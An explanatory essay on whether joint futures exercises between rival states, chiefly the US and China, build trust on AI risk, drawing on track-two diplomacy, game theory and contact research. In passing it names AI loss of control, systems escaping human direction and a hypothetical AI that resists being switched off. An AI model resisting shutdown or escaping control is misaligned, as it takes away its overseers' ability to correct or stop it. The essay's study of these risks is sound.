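# Do joint futures exercises between rival states build trust on AI risk?

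## What joint futures exercises are and what building trust would mean

A joint futures exercise is any structured work in which people from rival states explore possible futures together. The participants might write accounts of the world in 2045, talk through an invented emergency, or build a computer model of a problem their countries share. For example, more than 30 Chinese and American participants worked through two invented cases about AI in Dubai on 15 and 16 November 2025, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). One case was about threats from non-state actors, and the other was about AI systems that behave inconsistently. CISS, the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, runs the dialogue with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The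 dialogue is unofficial, so the participants could not bind either government.

Supporters of joint futures exercises hope that the meetings will make rivals trust each other more, and that governments will then agree to limits or warnings they would otherwise refuse. For that to happen, a participant has to change their mind, the new view has to reach a government, and the government has to act on it. "Trust" can also mean at least four different things.

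### The tracks of diplomacy

Diplomats classify contacts between rivals by who attends. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, gives the usual definitions. Track one is direct communication between governments, through diplomats, heads of state and other officials. Track 1.5 brings officials together with outside experts in a less formal setting. NTI's example is a US-China dialogue on nuclear strategy that ran from 2004 to 2019, in which serving officials and military officers met with retired officials and scholars. Track two is unofficial talk between people outside government, such as the Israeli-Palestinian discussions that preceded the Oslo Accords of 1993. *Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar, 2023), an evidence review for the United States Institute of Peace, estimates that a typical track two meeting has 15 to 20 participants.

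These categories blur in practice. Joseph Montville, an American foreign service officer, coined "track two" in 1981, and scholars have argued over its meaning ever since. The book chapter *What Is Track Two Diplomacy?* points out that participants range from private citizens with no official ties to serving officials "acting in their private capacity". Kaye (2005), in *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy*, a study of dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia, counts a meeting as track two only if the participants have some access to official policymaking. Her narrower definition suits the question of influence, since a meeting whose participants have no such access is unlikely to change policy.

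Governments tolerate these meetings partly because they can disown them. R. David Edelman, a former US official who spent seven years in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that participants can look for overlaps in policy while governments keep "total deniability". Officials can then take up an idea or drop it. That deniability also makes it hard for anyone else to find out later which they did.

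### Three forms of exercise

A *scenario workshop* produces several plausible stories about how events could unfold. A common method, described in the UK government's *Futures Toolkit*, starts with a list of at least ten "critical uncertainties", which are very important developments that could go either way. Eight to twelve people or more spend four or five hours on the exercise. They restate each uncertainty as a line between two opposite outcomes, choose the two lines that matter most, and cross them to make a square whose four quarters each represent a different future. In the pandemic example on the facilitator's worksheet in the UK government's *Scenarios* (2024), one line runs from cross-border collaboration to national isolation and the other from a short pandemic to a long one. Small groups then spend fifteen minutes on each future, describing its economy, politics and international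 relations and giving it a name. The workshop produces four written narratives, which the toolkit stresses are not predictions, and sometimes a set of recommendations for each.

These guides assume that participants share a purpose, which rivals do not at the start. Rivals might have to bargain even over which two uncertainties to use as the lines. NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) reports that the American side tends to worry about cyber weaknesses and loss of control, while China thinks about the stability of its regime and self-reliance in hardware. The two sides would probably not pick the same two uncertainties, and they may learn as much from arguing over the choice as from the stories.

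In a *tabletop exercise*, participants say what they would do as an invented crisis unfolds. *Exercise Descriptions*, from FEMA, the US agency for disaster response, describes a basic and an advanced version. In the basic version, the scenario stays fixed and the group works through a list of problems. In the advanced version, a facilitator changes the situation by introducing prepared messages. Suppose one message reports a failing power grid and the next traces the fault to an AI system in the rival's territory. Each group must say whether it considers this an attack or a malfunction, and what it would do in the next hour. Such exercises usually produce a record of the decisions and a list of gaps in existing plans, and FEMA also includes changing perceptions among their aims. A crisis game goes further by having two or more teams, usually in competition, make moves under rules and deal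 with the consequences.

*Joint modelling* starts from a factual question on which the two sides disagree or know too little. It resembles the procedure in MIT's *Joint Fact-Finding*, in which opponents agree on the questions, commission studies from experts they all trust, and evaluate the results together. A Cold War example is RAINS, a computer model of acid rain that researchers at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) developed in 1984. Twelve national member organisations, including the American and Soviet ones, had founded the institute by signing its charter in 1972, according to IIASA's *Science Diplomacy*. The chapter *Acid Rain* explains that a policymaker could select a country's path of energy use, a pollution-control strategy and some measures of environmental damage. The model then simulated emissions, their movement through the atmosphere and their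 effects on the ground. Such a model has an advantage over a story or a discussion, because an official who doubts the other side's sincerity can still change the inputs and see what happens.

### Four things that people call trust

The most familiar meaning of trust is liking between individuals. People who have argued and eaten together for several years may come to respect one another, and many dialogues aim for this. Of the more than 100 dialogue projects in a survey that Fisher and colleagues cite, over half aimed mainly to build relationships, and only about 30 percent to produce proposals for official use. Liking seems to be neither necessary nor sufficient for cooperation between states. Kaye gives the example of France and Germany after 1945. The French began to cooperate because they judged it in their national interest, and warmer feelings came only after decades of regular cooperation.

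Trust in the strict sense is the belief that a state would rather keep to a cooperative arrangement than exploit it. An American scientist may think a Chinese colleague is entirely honest and still expect the Chinese government to break a promise when that serves its interests, because the colleague may not know what the government intends and may have no say in it.

A third belief is that a technology threatens both sides whatever the rival intends. This may give a government a reason to act even if its opinion of the rival has not improved. The AI dialogues mainly address four hazards. The first is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop it. The second is misuse by non-state actors, such as terrorists or criminals who use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The third is military accidents, including cases in which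 one side's malfunction looks to the other like an attack. The fourth is the use of AI in nuclear command, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and give orders about nuclear weapons. The newsletter aisafetychina reports that one Chinese expert has proposed "joint or parallel scenario exercises" on AI risks. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, hope that the two countries will come to see each other as "co-risk bearers".

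Belief in a shared danger can grow while trust in the rival falls. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes both governments taking AI safety more seriously over the summer of 2026 while their strategic mistrust grew. Edelman likewise says that the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue rests on mutual interest, not mutual trust. But shared fear can do only so much by itself, because a government that fears loss of control may also fear that its rival will press ahead regardless, and may conclude that it must do the same.

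A fourth meaning of trust is confidence that cheating would be detected. States that think badly of each other can still make a bargain if each can check what the other does and respond in time. An exercise might add to this confidence if the participants work out how to check a promise about AI. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that neither has any means of verification or enforcement.

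### From a changed mind to a kept commitment

Kaye divides a dialogue's work into three stages: participants take up new ideas, they adapt those ideas to conditions at home, and the ideas enter official policy. For AI risk, the sequence must also include making a commitment and keeping it. Peacebuilding researchers call the spread of a dialogue's effects beyond its participants *transfer*. The table lists each step in the full sequence, with the evidence that would support it and what could easily be mistaken for it.

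| Link | Evidence that would show it | What could pass for it |
|---|---|---|
| A participant changes view | Answers to the same questions before the exercise, after it and some months later, set beside those of similar people who stayed away | Politeness towards the hosts, or attendance by people who agreed already |
| The view or idea reaches the government | Dated briefing notes, or the memory of officials who had no part in the dialogue | An organiser's count of briefings given |
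| The government's belief or policy changes | Internal assessments, budgets or military doctrine that shift afterwards and draw on the idea | New public language, or a shift due to a new leader or an outside shock |
| A commitment follows | Drafts that show where the wording came from | A promise the government already wanted to make |
| The government keeps the commitment | Inspection, or restraint at a moment when cheating would have paid | A promise that no event has yet put under strain |

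A chain of five links can easily break. If, for illustration, each link held half the time once the one before it had held, all five would hold about 3 times in 100. Those odds might still justify an inexpensive meeting about a very large danger, but they are a reason to be careful with evidence about the first link alone, which is the easiest to collect. For example, a questionnaire that finds participants have become friendlier doesn't test the other four links.

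The early links are also hard to achieve together. Kaye finds that participants close to government tend to repeat official positions, while independent thinkers are more open to new ideas but often lack influence at home. In her account, an idea usually needs a "mentor", an official with the power to turn it into policy and a political reason to do so.

Unofficial dialogues can also influence policy by shorter routes. A participant may take office. I. K. Gujral attended unofficial dialogues between India and Bangladesh over the waters of the Ganges, and later became India's foreign minister and then prime minister. *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (Global Brief, 2015) likewise describes influence as a transfer of ideas and sometimes of people. Officials may also use a worked-out proposal from a dialogue when a negotiation begins, without anyone having changed their opinion of the rival.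 Even so, unofficial dialogues "rarely lead directly to an official agreement", according to *The impact of Track Two diplomacy on international agreements* (Jones, 2026). They usually help by opening contact between the parties or giving them room to consider new ideas.

### Why cause is hard to establish

If rivals hold a dialogue for five years and then sign an agreement on the same subject, the dialogue may have helped. But a thaw in relations may have produced both, or the governments may have wanted the agreement and used the dialogue to prepare it. Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council, described one such case to NPR. After China cut off military talks in 2022, American officials floated ideas in track two meetings for resuming them, then returned to formal channels, and the two presidents agreed to resume the talks in 2023. Someone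 who saw only the dates might conclude that the scholars had persuaded the officials, who had in fact proposed the ideas themselves.

Dialogues also take place in bad times, which counts against the simplest version of this objection. The Brookings-Tsinghua group held 14 rounds between October 2019 and June 2026, through some very poor years in the relationship. But a dialogue that continues through good years and bad cannot by itself explain why governments agreed to something in one year and not in another. Xiao, who helps run the Chinese side, thinks official progress on AI will probably require "a minimum level of mutual confidence" beforehand. If so, some of the trust that people credit to dialogue existed before the dialogue could have any effect.

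Jones (2021), in *Best Practices in Track Two Diplomacy*, counts confidentiality among the unusual problems facing researchers in this field. Secrecy can make it impossible to document a dialogue's influence or to refute an organiser's claims about it. There is also no standard test for evaluating dialogues. *Best Practices in the Measurement and Evaluation of Track Two Dialogues* observes that every dialogue is different, and that some people want to measure its effect on the conflict while others want to know whether it was worth the money.

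Much of the remaining evidence comes from people who took part. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, credits years of quiet track two talks with making possible the 2024 US-China statement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. He was in a position to know what the participants discussed, but he is judging his own work and may not know what moved the two presidents. Institutions can also get simple facts about their own influence wrong. IIASA credits its RAINS model with helping negotiators reach the 1979 convention on cross-border air pollution, which cannot be right because its researchers developed the model in 1984. The institute did serve as the modelling centre for the convention's 1999 protocol, so it may well have influenced that later agreement.

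## When talking can change a rival's beliefs

The record of past dialogues is hard to interpret, so it helps to work out beforehand what kind of talk could change a wary government's mind. Political scientists and economists have studied this with simple games in which each side's best move depends on what it expects the other to do.

### Why peaceful states still arm

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) begins with a story from Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag if everyone stays at his post, and all of them would rather eat stag than anything else. If one man leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Each hunter will therefore stay only if he expects the rest to stay, and he may doubt them because one of them might be impulsive or have doubts of his own. They can all end up chasing rabbits even though nobody wanted to.

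States also face what Jervis calls the security dilemma, in which much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could seize Germany's trade and colonies, so Germany had reason to fear them whatever the British intended.

The dilemma gets worse when leaders don't notice it. During the US Senate's consideration of the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation that felt threatened by it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. On that reasoning, a Soviet objection could only be evidence of guilt. A frank conversation might have helped, since Acheson could have learned that the fear was real. But Jervis also describes how British leaders in the 1930s showed a rival too much sympathy. They blamed the First World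 War partly on misunderstandings of this kind, so they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. Talking is useful only if it makes each side's beliefs more accurate, which sometimes means concluding that the rival is dangerous.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see the conditions for a security dilemma between the United States and China. A government has a reason to hurry if it thinks that whoever first builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could dominate the world. Its hurry then gives its rival a reason to hurry too. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so the two sides are likely to disagree about who is ahead.

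### Cheap talk and costly signals

Each side could tell the other that it means no harm. Game theorists use the term *cheap talk* for statements that don't directly affect payoffs, bind nobody and can't be verified. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that such statements can still be informative. Their example is Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer who doesn't. If she would be happier in the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability and the employer will learn nothing.

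A promise to hunt stag falls between these cases. Farrell and Rabin call a message *self-committing* if the speaker would want to keep her word once others believed it. They call it *self-signalling* if she wants others to believe it only when it is true. A hunter who expects the others to hunt stag prefers to join them, so her promise is self-committing. It may not be self-signalling, because a hunter who secretly plans to catch rabbits also gains if the others go after the stag and leave the rabbits to her.

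Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested such promises on 252 people in Barcelona, mostly students. One player in each pair wrote the other a note saying which of two moves they intended to make, and then both chose. In three versions of the stag hunt, both players made the cooperative move 13 to 21 percent of the time without notes and 86 percent of the time with them. Charness also ran a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. Senders promised to cooperate 79 percent of the time in that game, but only 10 percent of all moves were cooperative.

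Talk can evidently do a lot for players who both want to cooperate and know that about each other, but even then the size of the effect varies. In an earlier experiment that Charness describes, messages from both players raised the share of cooperative moves only from 19 to 42 percent. Charness's players could also see each other's payoffs, which governments cannot. American and Chinese officials don't know whether the other country's leaders are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, and they would hear the same friendly words in either case.

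Andrew Kydd, a political scientist, built a theory of trust on this uncertainty. In his theory, a trustworthy state prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting the other side, and an untrustworthy state prefers exploitation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain that Kydd's book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) treats trust as the probability that the rival is trustworthy. A state revises this estimate each time it sees the rival act. How far it should revise depends on how much more likely a trustworthy state was to act that way than an untrustworthy one, so an act that both types would have taken is not evidence of either.

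A *costly signal* is an act that a state with bad intentions would lose too much by imitating. Any state that cooperates risks being exploited, but an untrustworthy state also gives up a chance to exploit others. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, therefore concludes that reassurance can work when trustworthy states will take larger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. Kydd's main historical case is Mikhail Gorbachev, who reassured the Americans in the late 1980s by withdrawing from positions in Europe that an expansionist leader would have kept.

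Attending a dialogue is a much weaker signal, because a state with bad intentions also has reasons to send people. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track 2 Diplomacy*, a guide for philanthropists, lists several: collecting intelligence, exaggerating military capabilities, and trying to influence the other country's peace movement. The guide also criticises people who speak of "building trust" without saying how a meeting would do it.

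### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Two states must each decide whether to race ahead with a dangerous technology or hold back. The table gives the payoffs to a trustworthy state. The figures in brackets apply later, when racing brings an extra danger.

| Trustworthy state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | −2 (−4) |
| Race | 2 (0) | 1 (−1) |

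An untrustworthy state has the same payoffs except that it gets 6 from racing alone. It therefore races whatever it expects the rival to do, because racing gets it 6 instead of 3 if the rival doesn't race, and 1 instead of −2 if the rival does.

Now let *p* be the probability that the trustworthy state assigns to its rival being trustworthy too, and assume that a trustworthy rival would hold back. The state's expected payoff is 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 2, if it holds back, and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, if it races. Holding back is better when 5*p* − 2 is greater than *p* + 1, so *p* must be above 0.75. A state that puts the probability at 0.7 will still race, even though it thinks its rival is probably trustworthy.

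Suppose the state puts the probability that its rival is trustworthy at 0.5 and invites it to a joint futures exercise. Perhaps 95 percent of trustworthy states would attend, and 85 percent of untrustworthy ones. If the rival attends, the state's new estimate is the share of attending states that are trustworthy, which is 0.5 × 0.95 divided by (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.85), or about 0.53. This small increase doesn't change the state's decision. Now suppose the rival instead accepts an inspection of its laboratories, as 80 percent of trustworthy states would but only 20 percent of untrustworthy ones. The same calculation gives 0.8, and the state holds back.

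Refusing the invitation would be stronger evidence than attending. Only 5 percent of trustworthy states would refuse, against 15 percent of untrustworthy ones, so a refusal would lower the estimated probability that a state is trustworthy from 0.5 to 0.25. Governments may therefore keep sending people to a dialogue in bad years mainly because withdrawing would look worse.

Later meetings add little evidence, because a state that came to the first nine to gather intelligence will probably come to the tenth for the same reason. If each meeting were independent evidence, ten in a row would raise the estimate to just above 0.75, so the actual increase should be smaller.

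Suppose both governments come to believe racing is more dangerous than they thought, perhaps because an AI system built in haste could escape human control and harm everyone. If either side races, both lose a further 2. The untrustworthy state still races, since it gets 4 from racing alone and 3 if both hold back. For the trustworthy state, holding back is now worth 7*p* − 4 and racing is worth *p* − 1, so it holds back whenever *p* is above 0.5. Attendance brought *p* to 0.53, so the trustworthy state now holds back.

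The threshold falls because, if the rival holds back, the state would bring the extra damage on itself by racing. If the rival races, the damage comes whatever the state does, so it doesn't change the comparison between the state's two choices.

An exercise can therefore affect a decision by changing what the participants' governments believe about the shared danger, even if it barely raises their trust in each other. In this way, a dialogue can rest on mutual interest, as Edelman put it. This fits an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues, reported in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), that the superpowers could agree to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only once each was vulnerable to the other and both gained from the limits. Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability would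 mean for that technology.

In the example, a state needs some trust to hold back, however severe the danger. If its trust starts at 0.2, it rises only to 0.22 after the rival attends, and the extra damage would have to be about 10 instead of 2 for the state to hold back.

Both states must also accept that the danger exists, and each must know that the other accepts it. If only one state accepts it, the other still needs a probability above 0.75 to hold back, so it will race at 0.53. If the first state foresees this, it will race too. This is a reason for the two governments to study the danger together rather than in separate reports.

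Each state must also believe that its own racing is dangerous. Suppose officials think that loss of control is likely in the rival's careless laboratories but not in their own. They then expect extra damage only when the rival races, so their state's payoffs are 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, −4 for restraint alone and −1 when both race. The threshold returns to 0.75. An exercise that made the Americans worry only about Chinese AI, and the Chinese only about American AI, would not change either state's decision.

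A state that wants its rival to slow down has reason to exaggerate the dangers of AI. But the rival can often check claims about how AI systems behave, which it usually can't do with claims about a foreign leader's intentions. If a Chinese scientist reports that a certain kind of AI system resists being switched off, an American laboratory can repeat the test on its own systems without having to trust the scientist. Shared experiments, like joint models, have the advantage that each side can check the results for itself.

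### How far to believe the model

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's theory on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates. They paired players at random and made each one either benign, with the payoffs of a stag hunt, or hostile, with those of a prisoner's dilemma. Players knew their own type but only the odds of their partner's, and they chose whether to cooperate in each of two rounds. The stakes in the first round ranged from one-fifth of those in the second to twice as much. In Kydd's theory, cooperating in the first round should build the most trust when its stakes are in the middle of the range, because hostile players risk little by imitating cooperation when the stakes are low, and benign players are afraid to cooperate when they are high.

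The players behaved roughly this way. When the first round was worth a fifth as much as the second, benign players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative moves, and when it was worth twice as much they made nearly 85 percent. Pairs of benign players reached cooperation most often at the middle values, but much less often than the theory predicts. Even with high initial trust and the best stakes, two benign players cooperated in the second round only 54 percent of the time. When initial trust was low, they failed to cooperate then 60 to 80 percent of the time at middle stakes, although Kydd had argued that trustworthy states could reassure each other however little trust they started with.

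Some players seem to have discounted good evidence. Among benign players who would have done well to cooperate in the first round, those who defected raised their trust by an average of 0.19 after seeing a partner cooperate, compared with 0.25 for those who cooperated. The defectors also guessed their partner's type correctly less often (65 percent of the time, against 79 percent for the cooperators). Officials have more experience than students playing for a dollar, and more to lose, but if they discount evidence in a similar way, even an accepted inspection would raise trust by less than the calculated amount. Yoder and Haynes think worst-case thinking is a trait of some people, not a rule all states must follow, so the effect of a dialogue could depend a good deal on which official reads the report of it.

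Outside the laboratory, a state is made up of many people who disagree. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that American companies and other US-linked actors created almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. They add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. If that is right, Washington's estimate of China may depend more on lobbying at home than on anything a Chinese scientist does at a workshop. American leaders have also spoken of winning the race while repeatedly loosening controls on advanced chip exports to China, so a Chinese analyst could find support for either view of American intentions. As Jervis observes, leaders cannot bind their successors, so even an accurate estimate of a rival can go out of date.

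The payoffs are in dispute too. Many people who want to race think coming second would be a disaster. If a state that holds back alone loses 12 in the example instead of 2, the threshold rises from 0.75 to about 0.93, and adding the shared danger lowers it only to about 0.81. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative was to lag behind. An exercise could accidentally encourage this attitude, because a vivid scenario in which the rival wins the race and rules the world may make participants more afraid of losing than of racing.

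Evidence that a state could survive being second would have the opposite effect. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues discuss, argues that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome the measures a country could take to protect its nuclear deterrent. Jervis argues more generally that a state that can withstand being cheated has less need to act on its fears. Apart from any signal it sends, inspection also helps by giving warning. If early warning reduced the loss from −2 to 0 for a state that showed restraint when its rival did not, the threshold in the original example would fall to 0.5, even if neither side changed its beliefs about loss of control.

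Grave danger does not always make states more careful. In the example, states can only race or hold back, but a real government might also attack. Rendall and colleagues note that states have fought preventive wars when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. They doubt that either government would attack a nuclear-armed rival over research that looked harmless, but think the risk would grow if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. A government might also decide to race because of the danger. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a lead so that it could later give up some of it to make its systems safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that the race would take time and money away from safety research, and that China might not wait quietly while the United States pulled ahead.

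Fear can also encourage bluffing. Jervis explains that if both sides would suffer more from a breakdown than from being exploited, the game becomes *Chicken*, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A state that expects its rival to race will then hold back to avoid the worst outcome, so each side tries to convince the other that it won't give way. Jervis lists pretending not to understand the situation as one tactic. A delegation at a joint exercise might therefore hide how worried it was, hoping the other side would slow down first.

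### Can dialogue change what a state wants?

Kydd's model takes each state's preferences as given. A signal can reveal that a rival is trustworthy but can't make it trustworthy, and the theory does not explain why Gorbachev wanted something different from earlier Soviet leaders. Wheeler (2008), drawing on the philosopher Martin Hollis, objects more fundamentally that trust in the ordinary sense requires a willingness to pass up gains from exploiting others. People who care only about their own gains can never quite give up that chance. *Constructivists*, scholars who think that states' interests develop through social contact and shared ideas, reply to Kydd that years of dialogue can change the payoffs. In the example, a rival that came to value racing alone at 2 instead of 6 would have become trustworthy.

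Some of this work is about meetings between leaders. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-4* discusses Wheeler's later argument that leaders of enemy states can develop "bonding trust" by meeting face to face. *Social bonding in diplomacy* (Holmes and Wheeler, 2019) cites research in psychology and neuroscience on how personal contact helps people read each other's intentions. Scholars at a workshop cannot act on such a bond as leaders can, so they have to have influence in some other way.

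The political scientists Peter Haas and Emanuel Adler described *epistemic communities* in a 1992 special issue of *International Organization*. They defined these as networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and values that guide what they want done. Leaders who face a new technical problem are often unsure where their country's interests lie, so they ask the experts. If experts in two rival countries belong to the same network, both governments may hear similar advice. Some of the experts also take posts in ministries, where their view can outlast a particular leader.

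Haas studied efforts to clean up the Mediterranean and argued that governments did most where marine scientists had gained influence inside the administration. Adler argued that American strategists worked out the main ideas of nuclear arms control before Soviet officials took them up, partly through contacts such as the Pugwash conferences of scientists. In both cases, sceptics can object that a government that already wanted cleaner water or fewer missiles would have promoted experts who agreed with it. AI presents a further difficulty, because Hatz lists disagreement about the risks among the ways the field differs from nuclear weapons. Specialists who disagree about what causes a problem are not yet an epistemic community in Haas and Adler's sense, though joint research might help them become one.

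Even if a state's interests change, it still needs to signal the change to its rival. Gorbachev's new aims reassured American officials only after he had acted on them in ways that required some sacrifice. Outsiders also struggle to tell a state with new interests from one that has merely become afraid of the technology, since both hold back. If the danger later turns out to be smaller than they had feared and cheating becomes safe and profitable, the frightened state would probably start racing again, while the state with new interests would not.

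## What dialogue workshops change in participants, and how much reaches governments

Most of the direct evidence on how dialogue changes people comes from ethnic and civil conflicts, where organisers have brought enemies together since the 1960s. Their best-known method is the *problem-solving workshop*, and the organisers of many later track two meetings between states have borrowed from it.

### Inside a problem-solving workshop

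John Burton, an academic in London who had run Australia's foreign ministry, held the first such workshop in 1965, while Indonesia was fighting an undeclared war against Malaysia. Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard, helped at Burton's workshop on Cyprus the next year. He then adapted the method for Israelis and Palestinians and worked with them for several decades.

Burton believed that negotiators get stuck because they bargain over positions, such as who will hold a piece of land. These positions come from needs, such as security and recognition, which people will not trade away. Both sides can sometimes satisfy their needs in full, even when they can't both have the land, because one people can gain recognition without the other losing its own.

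The organisers of a workshop in Kelman's style typically choose people whose opinions carry weight at home but who don't decide policy, such as members of parliament, journalists, retired officers and scholars who advise leaders. They usually invite three to six from each side and meet each group separately to explain the procedure before the joint sessions. Participants may not quote each other afterwards and don't have to agree to anything, so they have less reason to perform for an audience at home. Facilitators, often social scientists, ask them to speak to each other and to explain the conflict instead of arguing about who is to blame, but don't propose a settlement.

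Each side then describes what it needs and what it fears. The other side asks questions until it understands, but doesn't have to accept that the fears are justified. Participants wait until both sides have done this before looking for ideas that would meet both sets of needs. They also discuss what would stop each leader from accepting such an idea and how the other side could make accepting it easier. The participants go home after about three days.

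Fisher and colleagues describe a similar scheme called ARIA, in which participants first blame each other, then recognise some of their own fears in the other side, invent solutions together and plan what to do next. Under this scheme, an angry first day is expected and doesn't mean the workshop has failed.

If organisers used the method for AI, an American participant might start by demanding that China limit its military AI, and a Chinese participant by demanding an end to chip export controls. When the facilitator asked what they feared, the American might describe a surprise attack by a system nobody can counter, and the Chinese participant might describe being kept behind permanently. These fears also conflict, but there are more ways to ease them than to reconcile the two demands.

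Kelman thought that a workshop had to change its participants and also bring those changes into politics, and that what helped with one task could hurt the other. For example, three days of privacy make it easier for participants to think differently, but their colleagues miss the discussions, which can make the new ideas harder to pass on.

### What contact changes in people

The idea that meeting the other side improves attitudes goes back to the psychologist Gordon Allport, who proposed in 1954 that contact reduces prejudice under certain conditions. The conditions, as Fisher and colleagues list them, are that people meet as equals in a friendly setting, work together on a task in which each group depends on the other, and have the support of the institutions around them. Organizers of a dialogue between rival states can usually arrange all of these except institutional support, since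 ministries and parliaments at home may dislike the dialogue.

*A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) pooled 713 samples from 515 studies, covering about 250,000 people in 38 countries. In 94 percent of the studies, people who had more contact with another group were less prejudiced against it. The average correlation between contact and prejudice was −0.21, and it strengthened to −0.33 in the more rigorous experiments. These effects are modest, with contact accounting for about 4 percent and 11 percent of the variation in prejudice, respectively. The improvement usually extended to the whole of the other group. Pettigrew and Tropp found no sign that it arose merely because tolerant people seek more contact.

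In a stricter 2019 review, Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green included only the 27 studies they found that assigned people to contact at random and measured the results at least a day later. These studies also suggested that contact typically reduces prejudice, but the effects were substantially weaker for racial and ethnic prejudice. None tested the effect on racial or ethnic prejudice in adults over 25, and almost everyone at a security dialogue is older than that.

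The effects of a dialogue workshop can last at least a year. In *Long-Term Effects of Peace Workshops in Protracted Conflicts*, Malhotra and Liyanage (2005) followed people who had attended a four-day peace workshop in Sri Lanka during the long conflict between the Sinhalese majority and the Tamil minority. A year later, participants reported more empathy for the other ethnic group than two control groups did, and gave more money to help poor children of that group. The donations are better evidence than the questionnaire answers because people are less likely to give money just to be polite. The workshop may not have caused all of the difference, since people who attend peace workshops may already be more sympathetic than those in the control groups.

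Sri Lanka's civil war resumed in 2006 and ended three years later when the army defeated the Tamil Tigers. Nobody could expect a few workshops to prevent that. The participants may well have kept their empathy throughout the war. The workshops would then have succeeded with the participants, but this would not have helped anyone trying to influence the government.

Feelings and behaviour don't always change together. Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren ran a randomised trial with 849 young Christian and Muslim men in Kaduna, a Nigerian city with a history of religious riots. Some took sixteen weeks of computer classes in mixed groups, some took them only with men of their own religion, and some took no classes. Prejudice did not change, but men in the mixed classes discriminated less against the other religion than men in the separate ones. Much of this gap arose because men in the separate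 classes discriminated more than those who took no classes. If that result holds more widely, experts who discuss a rival only with compatriots may be hardening their views, and a joint meeting could be worth holding just to prevent this.

Salma Mousa's 2020 experiment in Iraq tested whether getting to know some members of a group makes people friendlier towards the rest. Mousa assigned Christians who had fled the Islamic State to football teams that were either all Christian or partly Muslim. Christian players on mixed teams became friendlier towards Muslims in the league, and some were still training with Muslims six months later. Their behaviour towards Muslims they had never met changed little, if at all. This is discouraging for diplomacy, because a participant's opinion of a rival government is mostly about people who weren't at the meeting.

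Fisher and colleagues report that most evaluations of dialogue find gains in participants' empathy and trust, but studies disagree on whether these gains last. Some find that they fade or reverse once people return home, especially if the conflict continues. Few evaluations have used random assignment. One study of a dialogue between Georgians and Abkhaz found that trust rose, but researchers know very little about why. There is also little evidence that participants pass these changes on to the people around them. A trial in Lebanon, reported in 2025, found that contact and empathy lessons reduced prejudice but found no significant effect on participants' parents.

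### Trying to see the rival's point of view

Listening to each other's fears is supposed to help workshop participants see the conflict as the other side sees it. Psychologists call this *perspective-taking*. It differs from sympathy because a person can understand an enemy's reasoning without caring about the enemy. Survey experiments can test perspective-taking on its own with large numbers of people, including Americans and Chinese.

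The most relevant experiment is not encouraging. For *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) surveyed the public in the United States and China. The survey used two invented confrontations, one in the South China Sea and one around Hawaii, according to Abbe (2026) in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a monograph for the US Army War College. Respondents on each side thought their own country was acting defensively and the other offensively, as the security dilemma predicts, and Chinese respondents judged American intentions far more harshly than Americans judged Chinese intentions. Some respondents had to consider how the other side saw the situation before answering. This made Americans more willing to answer a conciliatory step with one of their own, but it made Chinese respondents more inclined to escalate in reply to the same step.

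Perspective-taking seems to have strengthened what the Chinese respondents already believed. Someone who thinks the United States is aggressive will imagine an aggressive American, and then see more hostility in whatever the Americans do. An inspection or a withdrawal, as in the earlier example, raises trust only if the other side sees it as a concession, but a government that sees it as weakness may push harder.

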